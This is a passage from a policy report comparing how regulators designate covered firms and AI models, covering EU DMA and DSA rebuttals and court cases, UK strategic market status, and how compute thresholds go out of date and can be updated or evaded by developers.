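If Congress let an agency designate AI models or developers, it would need to specify what the agency must prove. Under a law that required only a "threat to public safety", developers could challenge designation with the arguments that won MetLife's case. Congress could instead let the agency rely on specified test results, and state whether the agency must estimate the probability of harm or the cost to the developer. The EU avoided part of this problem by basing designation on whether a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which the Commission can assess without forecasting a disaster.

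The Council's timetable would also be too slow for individual models. A developer could release a model and replace it with a better one in the 17 months that MetLife's review took. Designating developers would make more sense, because they remain when their models change. But the 85% test would be a poor one to copy, because it could exclude Google, a leading AI developer that earns most of its money from advertising.

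Ending a designation would also work differently for AI developers. GE Capital could sell businesses until its failure no longer threatened the financial system. A developer that stops offering an open-source model cannot recall the copies people already have, so the risk could remain after a regulator lifted the developer's duties.

The Council's original screen is the easiest part of its process to adopt. Companies with less than $50 billion in assets could be fairly confident that the Council would not examine them, although it kept the right to do so. The European Commission has published no similar floor for designating AI models. If it announced that it would not normally consider models trained with less than, say, 10^24 FLOP, small developers could plan with more confidence, and the Commission could still designate an exceptional model below that level.

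## Designating gatekeepers and very large platforms in digital markets

The presumption in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 is the closest tested parallel to the one in the AI Act. The European Commission judges rebuttals under both laws, using standards that are worded almost identically. No rebuttal under the AI Act is publicly known, but the Commission has decided more than a dozen under the DMA, and a court has reviewed one of those decisions in detail.

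The DMA limits what the largest digital companies, called gatekeepers, can do to the businesses and people who depend on them. For example, a gatekeeper may not favour its own products over rivals' products. The law applies to ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

### Three requirements and their numbers

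Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three qualitative requirements. The Commission presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches the figures set for that requirement.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
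| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

The figure of 10,000 business users reappears in Annex XIII of the AI Act, where it supports a presumption about a model's reach.

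A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. The company must comply within six months of designation. Delay harms the public, because the company has no gatekeeper duties while the Commission considers its arguments. Under the AI Act, delay burdens the provider instead, because the duties apply at once.

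The company must submit its arguments with the notification and show that "exceptionally", because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the requirements despite reaching the numerical thresholds. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission can reject them within the 45 days. If they do, the Commission can open an investigation, an intermediate stage that the AI Act lacks and that should take about five months. In some cases the Commission has accepted a company's arguments without an investigation.

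The Commission can also designate a company that misses one or more thresholds but meets all three underlying requirements. This takes a market investigation of about a year. It can consider the company's size, its user numbers, its advantages from data, how hard it is for users to leave, and "other structural business or service characteristics". If a company below the thresholds persistently obstructs an investigation, the Commission can designate it on the facts available.

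### How often rebuttals have succeeded

Seven companies notified the Commission in July 2023, and on 5 September it designated six of them as gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It did not designate the seventh, Samsung, whose browser met the thresholds, because the company gave sufficient reasons why the browser was not an important gateway (Library of Congress, 2023).

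| Service | Met the thresholds? | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Yes | Not designated | 5 September 2023 |
| TikTok | Yes | Designated, arguments rejected without an investigation | 5 September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Yes | Not designated after an investigation | 12 February 2024 |
| iPadOS | No | Designated after an investigation | 29 April 2024 |
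| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Yes | Not designated | 13 May 2024 |
| X, the social network | Yes | Not designated after an investigation | 16 October 2024 |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Yes | Not designated | February 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | No | Preliminary view in favour of designation | 25 June 2026 |

The Commission gave the same basic reason for not designating each service that met the thresholds but was left out, which was that the service was not an important gateway. VLAIO's *Digital Markets Act*, which reproduces the Commission's 2023 announcement, gives this reason for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. Apple had argued that people used iMessage for personal messages, not to deal with businesses. Apple Maps and Apple Ads were small in the EU compared with their rivals.

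Twelve services in the table met the thresholds but were not designated, while the Commission designated 22 services in the first round. Exceptions have therefore not been especially rare, although the word "exceptionally" suggests that rebuttals should rarely succeed. Most of the twelve were secondary products of very large companies. A company such as Microsoft easily passes the turnover test, and it can reach 45 million people by installing its browser on enough computers, even if most of those people prefer Chrome.

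Microsoft won exemptions for Bing and Edge by arguing that they were much smaller than Google's competing services. Its figures put Bing at 3.6% of search engine activity, 25 times smaller than Google Search, and Edge at 5.8% of browser activity, ten times smaller than Chrome. SCL's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* lists both among the services that the Commission decided to investigate in September 2023. The Commission accepted Microsoft's case five months later. Opera, which makes a competing browser, has challenged the decision on Edge in court, so an exemption can lead to litigation too.

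These figures look like market shares, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Into the final stretch* (2023) reports officials saying publicly that they would not accept market share as a reason to rebut a designation. Using the figures is compatible with that position because Recital 23 of the DMA lets a company compare its service with the whole legal category it belongs to. The recital excludes arguments about how to define a market, which can occupy economists for years in a competition case. Microsoft could therefore argue that Bing was a small part of all search, but not that it competed in a wider market for information.

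### Designation below the thresholds

The Commission designated Apple's iPadOS less than eight months after opening its investigation, even though iPadOS had too few end users to meet the threshold. The number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to increase, and iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in, because people were reluctant to leave Apple's other products and app developers needed iPad customers.

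The iPadOS case was fairly easy because the system narrowly missed one threshold and far exceeded another. Cloud computing is harder because the thresholds count the people and businesses that use a service, which works well for an app but badly for computing power that companies rent to run their own services. In 2023 the Commission designated no cloud services.

The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025, as announced in *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Seven months later, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, with entrenched customers who would find it expensive to switch. The Commission also found that a cloud company's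 AI tools and partnerships had become decisive for many customers, and that the two companies kept much of the new demand within their own ecosystems.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the final decisions were in draft and could be delayed. AWS objected that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that more rules could deter investment. No final decision was publicly known by early December 2026, more than a year after the investigations opened.

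A designation can also end. In April 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from Meta's list of designated services because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years, look for new ones every year and keep a public list of them.

No AI chatbot was publicly known to be on that list by early December 2026. The three-year rule delays the presumption for any service that grows quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the following six months. If the Commission counted only those users, the earliest three-year period would be 2025 to 2027, and the presumption could not arise until 2028. To act sooner, the Commission would have to open an investigation and show that ChatGPT was an important gateway.

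### What ByteDance could not prove

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was the only one of the six whose EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*. It met the alternative test of market value, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance accepted these numbers but argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet rather than a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without an investigation. ByteDance challenged the decision in court and lost on 17 July 2024.

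The General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) is the fullest account so far of what a company must show to rebut a numerical presumption in EU digital law. The last column below is inferred from the gaps the judges found in ByteDance's evidence.

| ByteDance's argument | Why it failed | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Its EU turnover was low | The market-value threshold was enough to create the presumption | Evidence that it could not earn much more from its EU users in the near future |
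| Most of its market value came from China | It could spend that wealth on strengthening TikTok in Europe | Proof of cultural or legal barriers that prevented this |
| It lacked an ecosystem of connected services like Meta's | A single service can be a gateway, and ByteDance had only asserted the point | A description of its EU services and how they related to one another |
| 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram, and 77% used Facebook | Using several social networks is normal, and does not mean using them equally | Data on how much time people spent on each |
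| TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram | It had reached about half their size within a few years | Figures for all social networks, submitted with the notification |

ByteDance did win one important point of principle when the court held that rebuttal evidence need not be numerical. Under Recital 23, the Commission is to consider only evidence that relates directly to the quantitative criteria. For the third requirement, the recital's only example is the number of years the service has met the thresholds, which largely repeats the threshold itself. The court reasoned that if no other evidence were admissible, no company could ever rebut the presumption, although the law allows it.

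The court held that a company must show with "a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong in its case. This is a high standard, and raising doubts does not meet it. However, the company need not prove this conclusively, because at this stage it is only seeking an investigation. ByteDance also noted that in other decisions the Commission had distinguished arguments that justified an investigation from those that "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a service was not a gateway. The court did not need to rule on that distinction, but it would explain why the Commission decided immediately not to designate Gmail and took five months to reach the same decision on iMessage.

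In court, ByteDance argued from a new calculation that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine large platforms. This was much closer to the evidence that had worked for Microsoft, but the court refused to consider it because ByteDance had not submitted it with its notification. The judges also thought the comparison was faulty because it included YouTube, which belongs to a different legal category.

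The Commission made a legal error too, by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company met the other financial threshold. The court held that low turnover could count in combination with other evidence, but it upheld the decision despite the error because none of the other evidence was good enough.

ByteDance's argument that people use several apps failed. Its data showed that more than 65% of the users of each social network it listed also used two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, almost no social network could be a gateway, although the legislature had included social networks in the law. In any category, an argument that applies to nearly every service is an objection to including that category in the law, and the Commission does not have to accept it as grounds for an exception.

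The last presumption concerned TikTok's entrenched position. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*, the court found that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since consolidated its position, even after Meta and Alphabet launched competing video services. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which can review the judgment only on points of law.

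The judgment suggests that the provider of an AI model above 10^25 FLOP should submit its best comparison with other models at the start. Showing that the model was somewhat weaker than the best ones would probably not be enough, just as it was not enough that TikTok was half the size of Facebook. A provider whose model was far behind the frontier on widely used tests would be in a position more like Microsoft's with Bing. The argument that compute is a poor measure of danger would probably fail, because it applies to every model above the threshold.

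The analogy is limited because a DMA company has to dispute what user numbers from years of business mean, whereas an AI provider may have only forecasts to offer. Even if the Commission accepts later evidence about a model, the EU courts might refuse evidence that the provider did not give the Commission before its decision.

### One number in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals with illegal content and other harms on online services. It has a stricter tier for "very large" online platforms and search engines, which must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and pay for independent audits. The tier has a single threshold, an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population.

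In practice, the DSA has a fixed threshold of 45 million users. The Commission issues a formal designation, but it has no criteria to weigh. A company can dispute the user count or argue that its service is not a platform or search engine, but it cannot avoid designation by showing that the service is safe. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, just over two months after the first figures were due. A designation ends if a service stays below the threshold for a full year.

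Zalando, a German fashion company, was one of two retailers that took the Commission to court in 2023. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used its website, but Zalando estimated that only about 31 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of the value of goods sold. However, people can see other sellers' goods without buying any, and Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen them. The General Court therefore held on 3 September 2025 that the Commission could count all 83 million.

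Under the judgment, missing data counts against the company that runs the service. This is reasonable, since nobody else could have collected the data, but it means that a platform's legal status can depend on how it keeps its records. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that did not record how much computing went into a model and how much into unrelated experiments.

The Commission lost a different case about counting users that month. Meta and TikTok had challenged their annual supervisory fees, which depend partly on user numbers. The General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in them instead of in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation. The court did not object to the method itself, and the ruling did not affect the companies' designations.

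Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the systemic risks of social media and that regulating its marketplace by size alone violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It held that the legislature had made no manifest error in concluding that marketplaces with more than 45 million users could pose such risks, for instance by exposing a large part of the population to illegal products.

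The court was reviewing a choice by elected legislators, so it asked only whether that choice was clearly wrong. An AI provider who challenged the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary would probably face the same test. The provider's factual case would be somewhat stronger than Amazon's, because compute is a less direct measure of possible harm than the number of people who use a shop. But the AI Act lets a provider rebut the presumption, which makes the threshold easier to defend as proportionate.

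### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

ChatGPT was hard to classify under the DSA, which defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it could use the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they see the designation as proof that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

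They also point out that OpenAI's latest count of 159.1 million users includes only those who use the search function, a fraction of the total. The risks people worry about with chatbots, such as bad advice to someone in distress, can arise in a conversation that involves no search. It is not yet clear how far the Commission can supervise those conversations under rules for search engines.

The designation was slow even though the test uses a single number. OpenAI's published figure was already far above 45 million in October 2025, but the Commission acted about ten months later. A numerical threshold is quick to apply only if everyone agrees on what to count. The designation does not affect whether OpenAI's models have systemic risk under the AI Act, because that law applies to the model and the DSA applies to the service. The Commission could therefore find that only one of them is covered.

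### The United Kingdom's investigations

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 relies much less on numbers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as search. The company's group must have turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK. Meeting this threshold makes the company eligible for designation but creates no presumption, so the CMA must still prove that the other conditions for designation are met.

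The CMA must look at least five years ahead and find that the company has both substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and a position of strategic significance. A company can have such a position because of its size, because many other businesses rely on it, or because it can extend its market power into other activities or set the rules for other businesses. The CMA has nine months to decide, which it can extend by up to three months for special reasons, and it must consult on a proposed decision. A designation lasts five years.

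| Activity | Investigation opened | Designated |
|---|---|---|
| Google's general search | 14 January 2025 | 10 October 2025 |
| Apple's mobile platform | 23 January 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Google's mobile platform | 23 January 2025 | 22 October 2025 |

The CMA used almost the full nine months in every case, although none of the three was borderline. More than 90% of UK searches go through Google, and nearly all British smartphones run Apple's or Google's software. The CMA spent some of that time deciding what the designations covered. For search, it included the AI-generated summaries and the AI mode in Google's results but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep that decision under review. Applying the EU's thresholds would not have settled which products to include.

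A UK designation also creates few duties by itself. The CMA then imposes "conduct requirements" on the company, which it can tailor to the problem it has found, after consulting on each one. The EU's gatekeepers, by contrast, all have much the same duties from the start. The UK approach reduces the harm from designating the wrong company, because the CMA can impose very little on it, but it adds months to a process that has already taken nine months.

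### Speed, rebuttals and lawsuits compared

| | Digital Markets Act | Digital Services Act | UK 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the numbers | Create a rebuttable presumption | Decide coverage | Make a company eligible |
| Time to a decision | 45 working days, about five months with a rebuttal investigation, and from eight months to over a year below the thresholds | Just over two months for the first group, about ten for ChatGPT | Just under nine months |
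| Success of rebuttals | Twelve services in the table above escaped, while TikTok failed | No rebuttal on risk, and Zalando's challenge to the count failed | No presumption to rebut, and the CMA designated both companies |
| Lawsuits over designation | ByteDance lost after eight months in an expedited case | Zalando and Amazon lost after more than two years | None publicly known against the 2025 designations |

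The record of lawsuits is too short to show that designations are safe from challenge, and the companies with the best arguments under the DMA had no need to sue because the Commission had already decided not to designate them. ByteDance and Amazon did sue, but both had to comply with the law for most of the time their cases were pending. In November 2023 ByteDance asked the court to suspend its duties, and the court refused in February 2024. Amazon won a suspension of one duty, publishing a database of the advertisements on its site, but the Court of Justice reversed it six months later.

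## How fixed thresholds go out of date and who may change them

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users will mean about the same in 2030 as it did in 2022, because the EU's population changes slowly. A compute threshold goes out of date much faster, and in two opposite ways. Companies spend more on training, so more models cross the threshold each year. Training methods also improve, so developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold.

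### More models above the threshold

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 17 months. Cheaper computing explains part of the growth, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If performance per dollar rose as fast for rented chips, a training run of 10^25 operations that costs $14 million today would cost about $6 million in two years.

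Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, including two above 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached 10^25. This is the best public count, but its newest models date from about the middle of 2025, so it omits xAI's Grok 4, whose training run is the largest known at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI).

Two forecasts from 2025 suggest how far the numbers may have risen since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected total AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes, following the 2017–2023 pattern. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) started from investment in the largest training run. The table gives each forecast's central figure, with its range in brackets.

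| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, about mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | | About 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | | 235 (61–528) |

The 10^25 forecast was roughly on course in mid-2025, when the count had reached 33, up from Epoch AI's count of 24 at the end of 2024 and on the way to the forecast 45. The 10^26 forecast is harder to check. One of the two models on the list, Claude Opus 4, is included on the basis of a speculative estimate, and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning also assumed that 40% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 would go into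 training models for release. If companies used more of it for experiments and for serving customers, fewer models will have passed the threshold.

The number of models a law covers will differ from these totals. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models available only in China, but it may regulate companies that modify other firms' models, which the forecast leaves out. Both forecasts also count only models notable enough for Epoch AI's database. Even so, the median of 77 models would be a lot of work for the European Commission's AI Office, which has just over 40 people in its safety unit.

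### Capable models below the threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly training is becoming more efficient. It first places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. This allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

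They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, F its training compute in FLOP, and k the gain in capability from using more compute with the same methods. Better methods raise b. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

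e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in December 2025 would take only 10^25 by about March 2027. California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, became law in September 2025. Two years later, a developer could match a 2025 model trained at that threshold with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

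The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of k:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three families | 6× (1–50×) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| First Llama family | 5× (2–10×) | 17 months (12–40) |
| Llama 2 | 4× (1–10×) | 20 months (12 months to never) |
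| Llama 3.1 | 20× (7–50×) | 9 months (7–14) |
| Average, looking only at the most efficient models of each period | 9× (3–40×) | 13 months (7–25) |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they could not test, and they excluded distilled models, whose abilities come partly from another model's training. The EU does not count that other model's training compute, so distilled models may fall below its threshold sooner than the sixfold figure implies.

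Rising efficiency also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which models are above a threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores, which overstates the compute used for an efficient model. In a test of this method, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

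### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

Developers now also improve their models through extended reinforcement learning and by having them reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability progress roughly doubled from about April 2024. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one of these "reasoning" models.

The EU and the American states count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. But this stage comes late in training, and a developer may decide how much to do only after seeing how well it works, which makes total compute harder to predict before training begins.

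The thresholds do not count inference, the computing done when a model is used. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 and a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^17. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern inference, found no compute threshold regime that attaches duties to it. A threshold for inference would be hard to design, because the customer often decides how long the model works and the total is known only after use.

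Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made an early case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Some small models already outperformed much larger ones, and developers could improve a model in many ways that added little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker concluded that the thresholds then in force were likely to fail, and recommended thresholds that change as the field does, alongside other measures of risk.

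Events since have mostly supported Hooker on fixed numbers. Compute is a poor guide when comparing a model from 2026 with a threshold legislators chose in 2023, but it is still reasonable for comparing models built at the same time with similar methods, which is close to how Heim and Koessler wanted to use it. Ho and colleagues, for example, expected capability to rise steadily with compute in the three Llama families, and used that relationship to estimate k.

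### Whether a threshold should rise or fall

The threshold should rise if too many ordinary models are above it and fall if dangerous ones are below it.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods add about 0.3 points a year when compute is held constant. New models trained with 10^25 FLOP are therefore more capable each year, but they also fall about another 0.25 points behind the best models.

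Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, the threshold should track absolute capability. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could provide that help in 2025, one trained with 10^25 FLOP may be able to in 2027, so the threshold should fall. If the purpose is to cover the most advanced models, as with the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, there is reason to raise the threshold as older models fall behind.

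Even the second kind of law cannot simply tie its threshold to the largest training runs. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, while Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 in early 2025. A threshold high enough to exempt Grok 3 would also exempt newer models that are probably much more capable.

### Revenue and cost thresholds

Revenue thresholds go out of date much more slowly. California's $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so with inflation at 3% a year, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. The law would then cover somewhat smaller companies, but the legislature would have plenty of time to correct this.

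Delay is a bigger problem, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue soars therefore stays in the lower tier until the following January. The law counts gross revenue, so a laboratory that loses billions on sales of $600 million still meets the test. A laboratory that sells almost nothing falls outside it, a gap that California's proposed spending test would close.

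As compute gets cheaper, the amount of compute needed to meet a cost test like the one in SB 1047 rises automatically. If prices fell in line with chip performance per dollar, $100 million would buy four times as much compute after about three and a half years. This keeps ordinary models outside the law as training gets cheaper, but it also lets more of the efficient ones escape coverage.

### Four ways to update a threshold

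| Method | Example | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it, plus preparation | Parliament or the member states can veto it |
| New statute after official advice | California | About a year | Both houses and the governor must agree |
| Agency rule | July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Usually several months to a year | The agency can change only what the statute lets it change |
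| Threshold relative to the leading model | Proposals only | Automatic, or at each periodic update | Someone must know how large or capable the leading model is |

#### The Commission's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but does not specify whether the thresholds should go up or down. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. In its published answers, the Commission says it could adjust the existing number or introduce additional thresholds.

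Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, but neither can rewrite it. If the Commission adopted an act on 15 January 2027, the act could take effect in mid-April at the earliest. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

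The law lets the Commission act fairly quickly, but it has not done so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. France might care because Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

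In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the compute threshold. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, and no delegated act to change it was publicly known by early December.

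The Commission has some reason to hesitate before raising the threshold to 10^26. The presumption would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Commission would have to designate such models one by one with a power it has not yet publicly used. Keeping the current threshold means more notifications, but providers of weaker models can try to rebut the presumption. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. A fixed timetable would make it harder for the Commission to put off the decision and would tell developers when the threshold might change.

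#### Legislation in California

California's lawmakers knew that the 10^26 threshold might not last. Singer and Phillips-Robins link the Department of Technology's annual advice to the possibility that more efficient training could let riskier models fall below the threshold. The first advice is due by 1 January 2027. A bill passed that year would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the advice arrived would take about 1.7 × 10^25 by the time the law changed.

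The legislature can change any part of the law. It could lower the compute threshold, add a spending test or replace compute altogether, whereas an agency can only make changes the statute allows.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, could influence that choice, since several of its writers also worked on the report that shaped SB 53. In their summary, Singer and colleagues list "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions that will affect how California manages risk for years. They don't recommend a particular threshold or definition, but they warn that the state may get stuck with rules that don't work if it acts too early, and that the public may be exposed to serious risks if it waits. That tradeoff is a reason to revise the definition often and in small steps.

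#### Agency rules

An agency can usually move faster than a legislature. California's general rules for regulations require an agency to take public comments for at least 45 days and normally give it a year to finish. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the bill's definition this way. New York's new office can make rules but cannot change the numbers in the statute.

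If an agency can change a rule quickly, the next administration can also undo it quickly. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule of January 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the models it controlled, and Kumar and Manning note that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could adjust the figure. The bureau had not needed to do so by May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, days before most of it was due to apply.

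#### Thresholds relative to the leading model

A law could avoid repeated amendments by defining its threshold relative to the largest model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest model at the start of each three-month period. Extra duties apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of the compute used for that largest model.

With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the EU's figure and California's. If someone trained a model five times as large, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. A regulator could use that forecast to plan its staffing, but only roughly, because when Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2021,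 the median forecast was 9 models and the true number was 19.

However, this kind of threshold makes the second problem worse, because it rises with the biggest training runs while efficient developers need less compute each year. One company could raise the threshold for everyone by training a huge but mediocre model. The law would also stop covering a dangerous model when a competitor trained one ten times larger, even though the first model would be no less dangerous. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

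Developers would also find it harder to plan. Suppose a company starts a four-month training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a rival releases a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP halfway through, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 at the next update. The law would have to specify whether the threshold at the start of training or the one at release applies. The regulator would also need reliable compute figures from the leading developers, because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

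A threshold set relative to the leading model's capability would deal better with models that need less compute to perform well. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose this for the EU, with a benchmark score that a model must match and a reference model that the regulator replaces as the field advances. The law would then cover an efficient model that performed well enough, however little compute its training used. But the developer would know for certain whether the model was covered only after training it, so the law would still need another test for duties that begin earlier.

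## Splitting runs, misreporting compute and other ways to stay below a threshold

Better training methods let some capable models fall below a compute threshold by accident. A developer can also stay below one deliberately by changing how it trains a model, which company trains it or what it tells the regulator. The duties it would avoid depend on the law, and for a start-up they are light in California but much heavier in the EU.

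### Dividing one run into several

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and six months later trains the same model with another 6 × 10^25. Neither stage reaches California's threshold of 10^26. But *California SB 53* (2025) counts later training on the same model towards the total:

6 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

The model becomes a frontier model two thirds of the way through the second stage. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day, because the law also covers a developer that intends to use enough compute. The EU also adds up the stages. Splitting a run therefore has no legal effect when one company trains one model.

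Splitting a training run can still make its total compute harder to see. Seferis and Fist (2026) compare the practice to breaking up a bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. A developer could spread the work over several cloud accounts, in sequence or in parallel, or disguise it as another kind of computing. They conclude that cloud companies could probably detect all these methods, mostly from records they already keep, such as the customer's identity, the chips reserved and the network traffic.

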